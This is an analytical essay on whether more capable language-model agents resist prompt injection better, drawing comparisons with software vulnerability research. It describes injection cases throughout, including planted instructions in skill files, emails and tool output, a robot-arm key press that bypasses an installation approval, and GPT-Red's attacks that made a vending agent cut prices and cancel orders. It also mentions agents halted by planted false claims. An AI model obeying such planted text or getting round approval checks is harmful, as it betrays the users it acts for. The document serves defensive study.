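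A refusal can also result from a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues examined 100 runs that their judge had labelled as refusals, out of 37,836. In 98 of them, the agent had not completed the user's task. Some agents had stopped because planted text claimed that a business rule forbade the work or that a file was missing. Those attacks succeeded if the attacker wanted to stop the work.

Training against attacks can also produce this kind of false security. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that some agents with defensive training failed when they had seen only the system's instructions and the user's task. They had not yet read any tool output, so they couldn't have been reacting to injected text. The software around them kept retrying, and they failed in the same way until they ran out of steps.

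In ordinary software, the equivalent is often obscurity. A poorly written program with few users can have a clean security record simply because nobody has looked for its flaws.

An agent that resists an attack only because it is too weak to carry it out loses that protection when it improves or the attacker finds a simpler request. But engineers can also deliberately make an agent incapable of certain actions. *CapLite* (2026) fixes an agent's plan so that it can't branch on the data it reads, and a separate component checks the destination of every read. This protection doesn't depend on the model's skill, so weak models can have it too. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded against it on 15 small models. The protected agents completed 29.0% of their tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for undefended agents. Most of that gap came from the small models' poor planning.

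### More features and longer jobs

A system that does more gives attackers more places to attack. In Chromium, Camilo and colleagues found that the number of features developers had added to a file generally predicted future vulnerabilities better than any category of ordinary bug did. A feature that works well can still accept input that the old version never handled.

Adding capabilities to agents likewise gives attackers new openings. Skill files give an agent instructions for a particular kind of job. Users install them to make agents more capable, but whoever writes one can add malicious instructions. *Skill-Inject* (2026) found that even obvious injections in these files succeeded up to 70% of the time, and more often when the attacker could try several versions.

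Controlling a robot arm exposes an agent to attacks that wouldn't work on a coding agent without one. Sun and Zhang planted instructions in software updates and in the output of the program that controls the arm. In one scenario, an email tells the agent to limit how far a joint can turn, and the new setting still restricts the arm in later jobs. In another, the email asks the agent to press Enter with the arm while a window for installing malicious software is open on a computer. Agent software normally asks the user to approve such an installation, but the physical key press bypasses that safeguard.

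Evidence is mixed on whether longer jobs are riskier for agents, which read more text that an attacker might have written. Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps on ordinary tasks were hijacked more often (a correlation of about 0.5 across models), but that for any given model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a hijacking than shorter ones. The models that take more steps may differ in other ways, such as how readily they explore files they weren't asked to open. The number of places an attacker can write to may matter more than the number of steps.

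### Skills that also protect

Some causes improve both competence and security. Shin and Williams note that human mistakes lead to both bugs and vulnerabilities, and that people make more mistakes in code that is complicated or changes often. A team that simplifies its code or checks every memory access will remove some bugs and some vulnerabilities. These shared causes probably explain much of the overlap in Firefox, where most vulnerable files also had ordinary bugs.

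Better models can also recognise manipulation. In one run that Nguyen and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing documentation when it opened a file with a planted request to enable remote access to the machine. It identified the request as social engineering, described it as unrelated to the task, and carried on. Of the runs the researchers reviewed, 14 contained an explicit recognition like this, 13 of them from Sonnet 4.6. None of the 14 completed the user's task, though the spending limit on Sonnet's runs may partly explain this.

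Recognizing an injection depends partly on keeping track of where text came from. A model that understands web pages can use their structure as a clue to this, which may be why the models Khodayari and colleagues tested resisted injections better when a page kept its structure.

Reasoning before acting may help too, because it lets a model compare a new instruction with the user's request. Dziemian and colleagues ran the same attacks on two versions of Kimi K2. The attacks worked 30% of the time on the version that reasoned first and 35% of the time on the one that didn't. The gain is modest and comes from one pair of models, and the robot experiment shows that more reasoning doesn't always lead to more caution.

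The most encouraging results come from a recent model, Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attacks on the model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The risk in browsers may not be zero, because even with a true success rate of 2.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios. But the results show that a model can be both highly capable and very hard to hijack in some settings.

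### When skill should help

Skill should help most when an attack looks different from ordinary work. A model that is good at processing web pages can identify a hidden comment telling it to ignore its instructions as irrelevant to a summary. The attack is harder to detect when the injected text looks like a normal step in the job, and an attacker who can revise the text will make it look more like one. Similarly, careful programming prevents many memory errors in ordinary software, but it won't fix an open permissions policy if the owner asked for that policy and the programmer built it correctly.

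Practice in a particular setting also seems to matter. In the 2026 competition, attacks worked 2.5% of the time on coding agents and 4.8% on agents using other software tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have been closer to the models' safety training. The differences between settings are larger for some other models. GPT-6 Astra resisted more than 90% of attacks in PromptArmor's office tasks, but injections worked on it in at least 9 of 11 tasks when it controlled a robot arm. The attacks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but its resistance in office tasks clearly didn't extend to controlling the robot arm.

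If developers train a model to resist injections, its general ability may help it learn the lesson. Nguyen and colleagues tested two Llama models with and without SecAlign, a training method that teaches a model to resist injected instructions:

| Model | Attack success without SecAlign | Attack success with SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

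The larger model was harder to hijack only after the training, which cut its attack success rate by 74%, compared with 55% for the smaller model. The difference between the two models in each column could be due to chance, and the models come from slightly different generations. Still, we would expect this pattern if training determines whether a model applies a rule about whose instructions count, and capability determines how well it does so. The attacks in this test were fixed in advance. In the 2026 competition, where people could revise their attacks, they hijacked the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model too.

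## How much weight can the weak correlations and the comparison bear?

We would expect weak correlations if competence and security often occurred without each other. But small samples, missing data and differences between companies can also make a strong link look weak. In software, the samples are large enough to confirm a link, though the usual coefficients understate it. For language models, the estimates are so imprecise that capability could protect a model a good deal or not at all.

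### What 13 models can show

In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between capability scores and attack success (p = 0.3). This result isn't statistically significant, which means the data can't rule out a correlation of zero or many other values. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true correlation.

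Correlations can't go beyond −1 or +1, which makes their errors lopsided. The standard method therefore begins by moving to a different scale, with a formula called the Fisher transformation:

1. Convert the correlation: z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). For r = −0.31, z is −0.321.
2. Find the standard error, which depends only on the number of models: 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√10 = 0.316.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives −0.940 to 0.299.
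4. Convert both ends back: r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1). The interval runs from −0.74 to 0.29.

The competition's results can't settle whether the true correlation is −0.74 or 0.29. At −0.74, capability would account for about 55% of the variance in attack success, and the more capable of two models would be harder to hijack about three-quarters of the time. At 0.29, more capable models would be slightly easier to hijack. Even if the true correlation were −0.5, a study of 13 models would find no statistically significant correlation more than half the time.

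The same calculation gives wide intervals for the other tests:

| Test | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 competition: GPQA Diamond and attack success | 13 | −0.31 | −0.74 to 0.29 |
| INFUSE: MMLU-Pro and hijackings (judge) | 16 | −0.28 | −0.68 to 0.25 |
| INFUSE: ordinary tasks and hijackings (judge) | 18 | 0.07 | −0.41 to 0.52 |
| INFUSE: ordinary tasks and hijackings (automated checks) | 18 | 0.46 | −0.01 to 0.76 |
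| Copies of popular websites: ordinary tasks and attack success | 6 | −0.02 | −0.82 to 0.80 |

All five intervals include both zero and a negative correlation of −0.01, and most include much stronger correlations, both positive and negative. By contrast, the correlation of 0.28 between bugs and vulnerabilities in Firefox comes from 11,051 files, and its interval runs only from about 0.26 to 0.30.

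We can average the first two rows because they are nearly separate estimates, with only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, appearing in both. Weighting each by its number of models minus three gives a combined correlation of −0.29, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.11. The 2025 competition also found a negative correlation. The evidence from exam scores therefore leans towards capability helping, but doesn't establish it.

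Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes that every model is an independent data point. The 13 models in the 2026 competition came from nine companies, including three versions of Claude, two of GPT-5 and two of Nova. Models from the same company share training methods and often weaknesses. For example, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks transferred especially well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the 13 models provide only as much information as nine independent ones, the interval widens to between −0.81 and 0.45.

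### Narrow ranges and noisy measures

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ in capability. Height is a useful predictor of success at basketball in the general population, but much less useful among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Most models in the 2026 competition were recent flagships, so a narrow range of capability may have weakened the correlation there too. If the correlation were −0.55 across all models, it would shrink to about −0.31 in a group whose capability scores were half as spread out.

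A narrow range of capability can't fully explain the weak correlations, because INFUSE covered models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found a correlation of only −0.28. But a wide range creates another problem, since the weakest models may resist attacks only because they can't carry them out.

Noise also weakens correlations. If 70% of the variance in each measure reflected real differences between models and the rest were noise, a true correlation of −0.44 would appear as −0.31. Attack success rates in the competition came from thousands of attempts per model, but the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A model's rate could therefore depend partly on which of them concentrated on it. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear sign that models with more attackers had higher rates, but the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill.

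### Differences between developers

A confounder is something that distorts the apparent link between two measures because it is related to both. The developer is an obvious one here, since companies differ in both how capable their models are and how much work they do on security. In this invented example, each developer has three models, and each cell gives a capability score followed by an attack success rate:

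| Developer | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50: 8% | 60: 6% | 70: 4% |
| B | 60: 10% | 70: 8% | 80: 6% |
| C | 70: 12% | 80: 10% | 90: 8% |

Among each developer's models, the attack success rate is 2 percentage points lower for every 10 additional points of capability. Yet the correlation across all nine models is exactly zero, because Developer C makes the most capable models but does the least to secure them, which cancels out the benefit of capability.

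Confounding can also create a correlation even if capability has no effect on security. If the companies with the best models could also afford the most security work, their models would be more capable and harder to hijack. This may partly explain PromptArmor's ranking, in which the frontier models did best.

The effects of security work are even harder to separate from those of capability because the companies are involved in the testing. Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition and advised on its design, and its models were the most robust. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't have favoured Claude. But a company that helps design such tests may be more likely to train its models against the kinds of attack they involve.

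Trends within software projects can disappear when researchers pool the data. *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, a post on the blog of the student computing magazine XRDS, describes a study in which researchers used a tool to detect likely bugs in 115,214 versions of 17,505 Java projects. Across all projects, later versions had almost the same number of bugs as earlier ones, but within individual projects, the number of security bugs often rose or fell strongly from version to version.

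Some of those strong trends are probably due to chance, because the average project had fewer than seven versions. If a project has three versions with different bug counts, chance alone will put them in ascending or descending order a third of the time. Still, we can infer very little about any particular project from the pooled result.

### Problems with particular tests

The 2026 competition ran most models with reasoning switched off, to avoid disadvantaging models that can't reason before answering. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The capability scores came from other sources, mainly the research group Epoch AI, so a model's capability score may have been measured with reasoning on even though its attack success rate was measured with reasoning off.

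This mismatch could hide a benefit of capability if reasoning makes models more robust, but the evidence for that is mixed. Reasoning helped Kimi K2 modestly, but in the 2025 competition it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. A lack of reasoning can't explain Gemini's poor result, because Gemini had reasoning switched on.

In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues limited spending on each run to between $1 and $3, depending on the task. More expensive models reach the limit sooner, and they tend to be more capable. A run that hits the limit may end before the agent reads or acts on the planted text. The limit cut short Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, and that model had the lowest hijacking rate, so its result probably makes the negative correlation with MMLU-Pro look stronger than it should.

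The choice of models may have a similar effect. INFUSE's plot of hijackings against MMLU-Pro omits GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, three of the paper's 19 models. The paper doesn't specify which models the coefficient of −0.28 covers, but the 16 in the plot are the most likely set. A related calculation in the same figure used 21,532 runs, about 4,000 fewer than it would have used with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 included.

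GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are among the most capable models in the study. The judge classified them as hijacked in 19.5% of runs on average, almost exactly the average for the 16 plotted models. Adding them would therefore probably move the correlation slightly closer to zero. Given both problems with INFUSE, its evidence that capability helps seems weaker than a correlation of −0.28 would suggest.

### Undiscovered vulnerabilities

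Software researchers have much larger samples, but they can count only the vulnerabilities that people have found and reported. *Large-Scale Empirical Study of Important Features Indicative of Discovered Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of tcpdump, a program that records network traffic. The program had 140 reported vulnerabilities, 132 of which appeared in two batches in 2017. One group reported 90 of them in September, probably with the help of automated tools. Without the two batches, tcpdump would have had eight reported vulnerabilities, close to the study's best prediction of seven.

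The program had more reported vulnerabilities in 2017 because people had looked harder, not because it had suddenly become worse. The same thing happened to NTP, software that keeps computers' clocks accurate, which received 59 of its 77 reported vulnerabilities that year.

Uneven searching can make the link between bugs and vulnerabilities look either too weak or too strong. Suppose that people had found only half of the vulnerable files in Firefox:

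| Where the undiscovered vulnerable files are | Correlation between bugs and vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| There are none (the recorded data) | 0.28 |
| Split between buggy and bug-free files in the same proportions as the known ones | 0.40 |
| Spread evenly over the files not known to be vulnerable | 0.19 |

The last case could arise if people mostly searched for vulnerabilities in files that already had a reputation for bugs. They would then find a larger share of the vulnerabilities in those files than in others.

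Popularity has less influence on the results of language model studies than on those of software studies, because competition organisers can arrange for people to attack every model over the same period instead of waiting for someone to report a flaw. The attacks may still miss weaknesses.

### Comparing whole programs

Studies of Windows, Chromium and Firefox each compare parts of a single program, which usually have the same owner, security team and release schedule. Studies of language models compare products from different companies, so a fairer software counterpart would be a study of whole programs from different makers.

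Zhang and colleagues did this for 780 applications on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Between them, the applications had 6,498 reported vulnerabilities. These are some of the correlations with the number of vulnerabilities:

| Property of the application | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of recorded changes to the code | 0.44 |
| Age | 0.34 |
| Number of functions | 0.27 |
| Lines of code | 0.20 |
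| Number of contributors | 0.13 |
| Number of issues | 0.08 |

The number of issues is the closest measure to a bug count in this list, and it had almost no correlation with vulnerabilities. But developers also use issues to track planned work, and a popular program may have more issues simply because it has more users. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about bugs.

The stronger correlations with changes and age may partly reflect how long people have had to find flaws. SiberianCMS, for example, had more than twice as many lines of code as OpenCms but fewer reported vulnerabilities. It was less than two years old, while OpenCms had been available for more than six.

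Combining several properties appeared to work much better. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.875 with the actual numbers of vulnerabilities, but its average error was 6.4 vulnerabilities, and the average application had only 8.3. A few applications with very many vulnerabilities can produce a high correlation even if the predictions for most of the others are poor.

Two studies of software packages, which programmers download and build into their own programs, show how much the method can matter. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) examined 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages using OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that scores projects out of 10 for practices such as reviewing code before accepting it. Each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more vulnerabilities, although the researchers had expected fewer,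 and the score explained only 4% of the variance in the number of vulnerabilities.

Good practices are unlikely to have caused the extra vulnerabilities. The packages in the study had an average of 72 million downloads, and Zahan and colleagues suggest that the more widely used ones attracted more testing and attacks. Careful projects may also find and report more of their own flaws. The sample included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it left out any project that had none because of its good practices.

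*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), a much larger study, found the opposite. It analysed about 146,000 JavaScript packages and, after accounting for their age, size, downloads, developer activity and number of dependencies (the other packages they rely on), found that packages with higher scores had fewer vulnerabilities. The result held when the researchers used a matching method, which compares packages that are similar in other respects.

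The new controls may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the researchers also changed what they counted. The earlier study counted every vulnerability reported in a package itself, while the later one counted only unfixed vulnerabilities, including those in dependencies. A team that updates its dependencies promptly will do well on that measure even if its own code is no safer.

These two studies measure security practices more than general competence, though code review and regular maintenance are also part of ordinary good engineering. They give reason for caution about the language model results, because a comparison across products can get the direction of a relationship wrong if it omits a factor such as popularity. No study of prompt injection has yet included enough models to control for many such factors.

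### Can we compare the coefficients?

The strongest correlations in Windows Vista were about 0.29, close in size to the −0.31 in the 2026 competition. But a correlation of this size means different things in the two fields, because most parts of a program have no known vulnerabilities.

If a share p of files are vulnerable, even a measure that ranked every vulnerable file above all the others would have a rank correlation with vulnerability of only √(3p(1 − p)), because the files without vulnerabilities are all tied. With 1% of files vulnerable, roughly the share in Chromium, the highest possible correlation is 0.17. With 5%, it is 0.38. Attack success rates differ from model to model, so they don't impose this limit. A correlation of 0.29 in software may therefore reflect a much stronger link than one of −0.31 across models.

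A fairer comparison uses pairs of files and pairs of models. In Chromium, a random vulnerable file would have had more past bugs than a random neutral one about 60% to 70% of the time, depending on the release. For language models, a correlation of −0.31 implies that the more capable of two models would be harder to hijack about 60% of the time. The two links are about equally strong on this measure, but the estimate for language models still has a wide interval, and some of the model pairs have almost identical attack success rates.

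The two fields are therefore similar in a limited way. In both, the item that looks better is more likely to be the more secure of two, but often it isn't. We can't tell from the numbers whether this happens for the same reasons.

### Flaws that engineers can remove

Engineers can often remove a software flaw completely, which is one reason to expect different causes. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025.

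SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a website's search box. If the website pastes the attacker's text into its own command, the database may run both. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately. The database then treats the text as data, so this one change protects the query against any input.

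According to David C, language models have no equivalent, because they process instructions and data in the same way, by predicting what text comes next. Developers can train a model to prioritize some instructions, or mark which text is untrusted, but the model may still follow the wrong instructions. Blocking particular phrases doesn't solve the problem because an attacker can always reword them. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that outsiders can always trick into misusing its special privileges.

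However, SQL injection is an unusually favourable example for software. A parameterised query can't fix an open permissions policy, because the program is correctly applying the wrong rule. Websites also didn't become secure as soon as a fix existed. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, and David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010.

Prompt injection may also be more manageable than the contrast suggests. Even if a model can't reliably separate instructions from data, the software around it can limit what the model does, as *CapLite* showed. David C recommends such safeguards. Successful attacks may also become rare even if developers can't eliminate them.

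Fixing a program differs from retraining a language model in a way that matters for the comparison. When developers fix a flaw in a program, they usually leave the rest of its behaviour alone, so a program with many ordinary bugs can become more secure if its developers keep fixing its vulnerabilities. Retraining a language model changes how it responds to many inputs at once, which may remove a whole group of weaknesses or introduce new ones.

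Language models may also have an advantage, since getting better at understanding documents could help them notice an instruction that doesn't belong. The software evidence can't show how much this will help, because ordinary programs don't judge the intentions behind their input.

### A better test

A study would need about 80 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.31. There aren't 80 companies training frontier models, and testing more models from the same few companies would add less information than testing the same number of independent ones.

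An experiment would be more informative. A developer could train models of several sizes on the same data, and make two versions of each, one with training against prompt injection and one without. The results would help to separate explanations that existing studies can't:

| As models get larger, attack success without security training | As models get larger, attack success with security training | Most likely explanation |
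|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Capability protects models by itself |
| Stays the same | Falls | Capability helps models learn to resist attacks |
| Stays the same | Is lower, but by the same amount at every size | Security training works, and capability adds little |
| Rises | Rises | Capability makes models easier to exploit |

The test of SecAlign on two Llama models resembled a very small version of this experiment, and its results were closest to the second row.

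A full version of the comparison would need skilled attackers who could revise their attacks and had the same amount of time for each model. Researchers would record how often each model fell for an attack separately from how often it finished the attacker's task, so that they didn't mistake incompetence for resistance. They would measure competence on ordinary tasks in the same software, with the same reasoning settings and no spending limit that affected some models more than others. They would also report success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, since the ranking of models can change with repeated attacks.

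For software, the equivalent would be to choose several programs that do the same job, such as email servers from different makers, and have the same team spend the same number of hours attacking each one. The researchers would measure ordinary bugs separately, by running each program through the same everyday tasks. AI systems that search code for flaws make this more practical than it used to be, because researchers can apply the same search to every program, including those nobody has examined closely.

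## What has made software and models more secure?

Until someone runs experiments like these, the best evidence about causes comes from cases where security improved greatly within a few years and we know what the developers changed. In the clearest cases, most of the gain came from targeted security work, meaning training, tools or design intended to counter attacks. General competence helped most when people applied it to a security problem.

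### Safer languages for new code

In C and C++, programmers manage memory by hand. A mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers have long used such mistakes to steal data or take over machines. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Kotlin, prevent most of these mistakes. Either the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) rejects the faulty code, or the program stops before it touches the wrong memory.

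In Android, Google's operating system for phones, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019. As Google's engineers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages, leaving most of the old C and C++ in place, that share fell to 24% in 2024 (Vander Stoep and Rebert, *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, 2024) and below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

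Google could keep the old code without rewriting it because people keep finding and fixing its flaws. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Suppose a project's new code adds 100 memory flaws a year and developers fix a quarter of the existing flaws each year. The total settles at 400. If the new code stops adding flaws, the total falls to 300 after one year and 95 after five, without a rewrite.

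By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust. Engineers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in it and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had many more years to search the older code. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe". But even if engineers had missed 99 of every 100 such flaws in the Rust code, it would still have had far fewer per line than the C and C++ code.

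Rust also improved ordinary quality. Android's engineers had to withdraw larger changes about a quarter as often when the code was in Rust as when it was in C++, and code review took 25% less time. Rust is therefore partly a case of one cause improving both competence and security, as simpler code can. But Google adopted Rust for its security, and Vander Stoep describes the faster development as a surprise. The improvement also did not depend on hiring better programmers, because the language stops mistakes by skilled programmers as well as beginners.

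A safe language prevents one class of mistakes but not others. Rewriting the file-sharing program in Rust, for example, would not fix its open permissions policy.

### Proofs that cover every input

Tests try some inputs, while an attacker may choose any. Formal verification closes that gap for properties that people can state precisely. It has three parts:

1. Someone writes a specification, such as "this program never reads outside its own memory".
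2. A person or an AI system writes a proof that the code meets the specification for every input it covers.
3. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step of the proof.

If a proof checker accepts a proof, nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Testing on typical inputs estimates the average probability of failure, while a proof shows that the worst-case probability is zero for the property it covers.

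Formal verification is an old method, but it was rarely used because it took so much labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Their announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, adds that Claude sometimes had to patch a bug before it could prove a property, since no valid proof exists for code that lacks the property.

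General competence helped security here, because writing such proofs takes skill in both programming and mathematics, and weaker models couldn't have done it at this scale. But the libraries were no safer for that skill until someone asked for proofs. Capable models still write insecure code when their instructions don't mention security.

The guarantees these proofs provide can be narrow. One proof covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a type of processor. It rules out crashes from memory errors only for programs that do one thing at a time, with inputs up to a set size. A specification can also be wrong. If it stated that every account holder may open every file, a proof checker would accept a proof that the file-sharing program was correct.

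### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Nobody can write a complete specification for how an agent should treat an email, so developers rely on training. The simplest idea is to train the model to rank sources of text. Instructions from the developer come first, then those from the user. Text from web pages, files and tools comes last, and the model should treat any instructions in it as information about its contents.

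A model has to be trained to follow such a ranking. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, describes how to do this with two kinds of example.

- In some examples, the lower-ranked instruction fits the higher-ranked one. The researchers took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces, and put the pieces at different ranks. Training rewarded the answer the model would have given to the whole request.
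- In others, the instructions conflict. A web page might contain an order to forward the user's emails. Training rewarded the answer the model would have given if the order had not been there.

The first kind stops the model from learning to ignore everything of low rank. A model that saw only conflicts might refuse harmless requests.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version trained without the ranking. The version trained with the ranking resisted attacks better, including some types that were missing from its training. It also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. Both versions started from the same model, so a difference in general competence can't explain its better resistance.

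SecAlign, the method that made two Llama models harder to hijack, trains a model on pairs of answers to texts that contain an injected instruction. In each pair, one answer does what the user asked and the other follows the injected instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second.

Both methods depend on the attacks in the training data. If those attacks are crude, the model may learn to spot only crude ones. People can write better attacks, but slowly. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) argues that human testers can't produce the volume and variety of attacks that training needs, so the company trained a model to write them.

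### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a goal, to find attacks on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Its training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on text.

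GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train at the same time:

1. A scenario gives the defender an ordinary task and specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection, sees how the defender responds, and revises it.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if it causes a valid failure, which the scenario defines in advance.
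4. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
5. Training adjusts both sides, and the process repeats.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones. Without the fourth step, a defender could win by refusing to do anything.

Ordinary training reduces the average failure rate on normal inputs. Self-play targets worst-case failures by training the defender on the inputs an attacker currently produces, while the attacker keeps adapting to find inputs that still make the defender fail. The defender therefore practises on its own weaknesses, but only on those this particular attacker can find.

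*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, as a way both to measure robustness and to improve it. By the end of its training, it could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI also compared it with human attackers on a copy of the 2026 competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human attackers did so in 13%. Part of that gap may exist because an automated attacker can make far more attempts than a person.

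Two further tests used targets outside GPT-Red's training. One target was an AI-run vending machine, built by Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation, where it could see which tools the machine's agent used, and then attacked the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. An outside attacker would not normally have such a good simulation to practise on.

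The other target was a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, tested in 10 scenarios where the attacker's goal was to steal data. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only instructed to attack, and it used less text. So in attacking too, general ability alone was less effective than ability combined with practice.

### How much GPT-Red helped

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used weaker forerunners for every release since GPT-5.3. OpenAI reports these results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models:

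- On the company's hardest test of direct injection, it failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier.
- It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.
- Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning worked less than 10% of the time, compared with upwards of 95% on GPT-5.1. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this type of attack, which was also the most successful strategy in the 2026 competition.
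- It resisted more than 97% of attacks on several tests of indirect injection in browsing and software development.

A model can look secure because it refuses too often or has become less capable. OpenAI checked for this with general capability tests and harmless tasks designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and found that normal capabilities were unaffected. This is good evidence that the model became more resistant to attacks without losing skill, though OpenAI chose the tests.

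GPT-Red may not account for all of the sixfold improvement. GPT-5.6 was also more capable than the model it replaced, and other changes in its training may have helped. Still, greater capability is unlikely to be the main cause. GPT-5.5 was among the most capable models in the world when GPT-Red was breaking it, and four months of general progress would have had to improve robustness far more than the weak correlations between capability and robustness suggest.

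The pattern of the gains also suggests that they came from training against attacks. Better general judgement should protect a model against many kinds of attack, while such training should help most against attacks similar to the ones it used. GPT-Red's direct injections almost never worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a third of the attacks in PromptArmor's office tasks did. The tests differ in difficulty as well as in kind, so this contrast is only suggestive. Even so, it is a reason not to treat 0.05% as the chance that any given attack on GPT-5.6 Sol will succeed.

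### What the developers' own scores cover

AI companies publish safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Recent scores are high, but they vary with how the attack reaches the model.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's October 2026 results, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections therefore succeeded hundreds of times as often as direct ones (2.87% against 0.01%). If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one indirect injection through in 24 attempts.

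TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) likewise describes low failure rates for attacks in the chat itself and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email, but 0.910 against attacks through function calls, which developers use to give a model their own tools. About 9% of the function-call attacks therefore worked.

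| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Connectors | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Function calls | 9.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injections | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the attacks, the attackers and the number of attempts all differ. The direct tests don't include text planted in a web page or email, the main danger for someone using an agent. GPT-Red's attacks come from the system that helped train the target. The browser scenarios don't cover coding or email, and an attacker who can automate the work could make many more than 15 attempts.

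How secure a model appears can depend heavily on the number of attack attempts and the safeguards in place. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates its results by setting, by number of attempts, and by whether extra safeguards were on. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the safeguards reduced the share of successful attacks after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A single-attempt score would not have shown how much risk remained. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 didn't separate attack success by type of agent.

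OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor's outside test also found a large improvement. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because a developer can tune a model to its own tests more easily than to someone else's.

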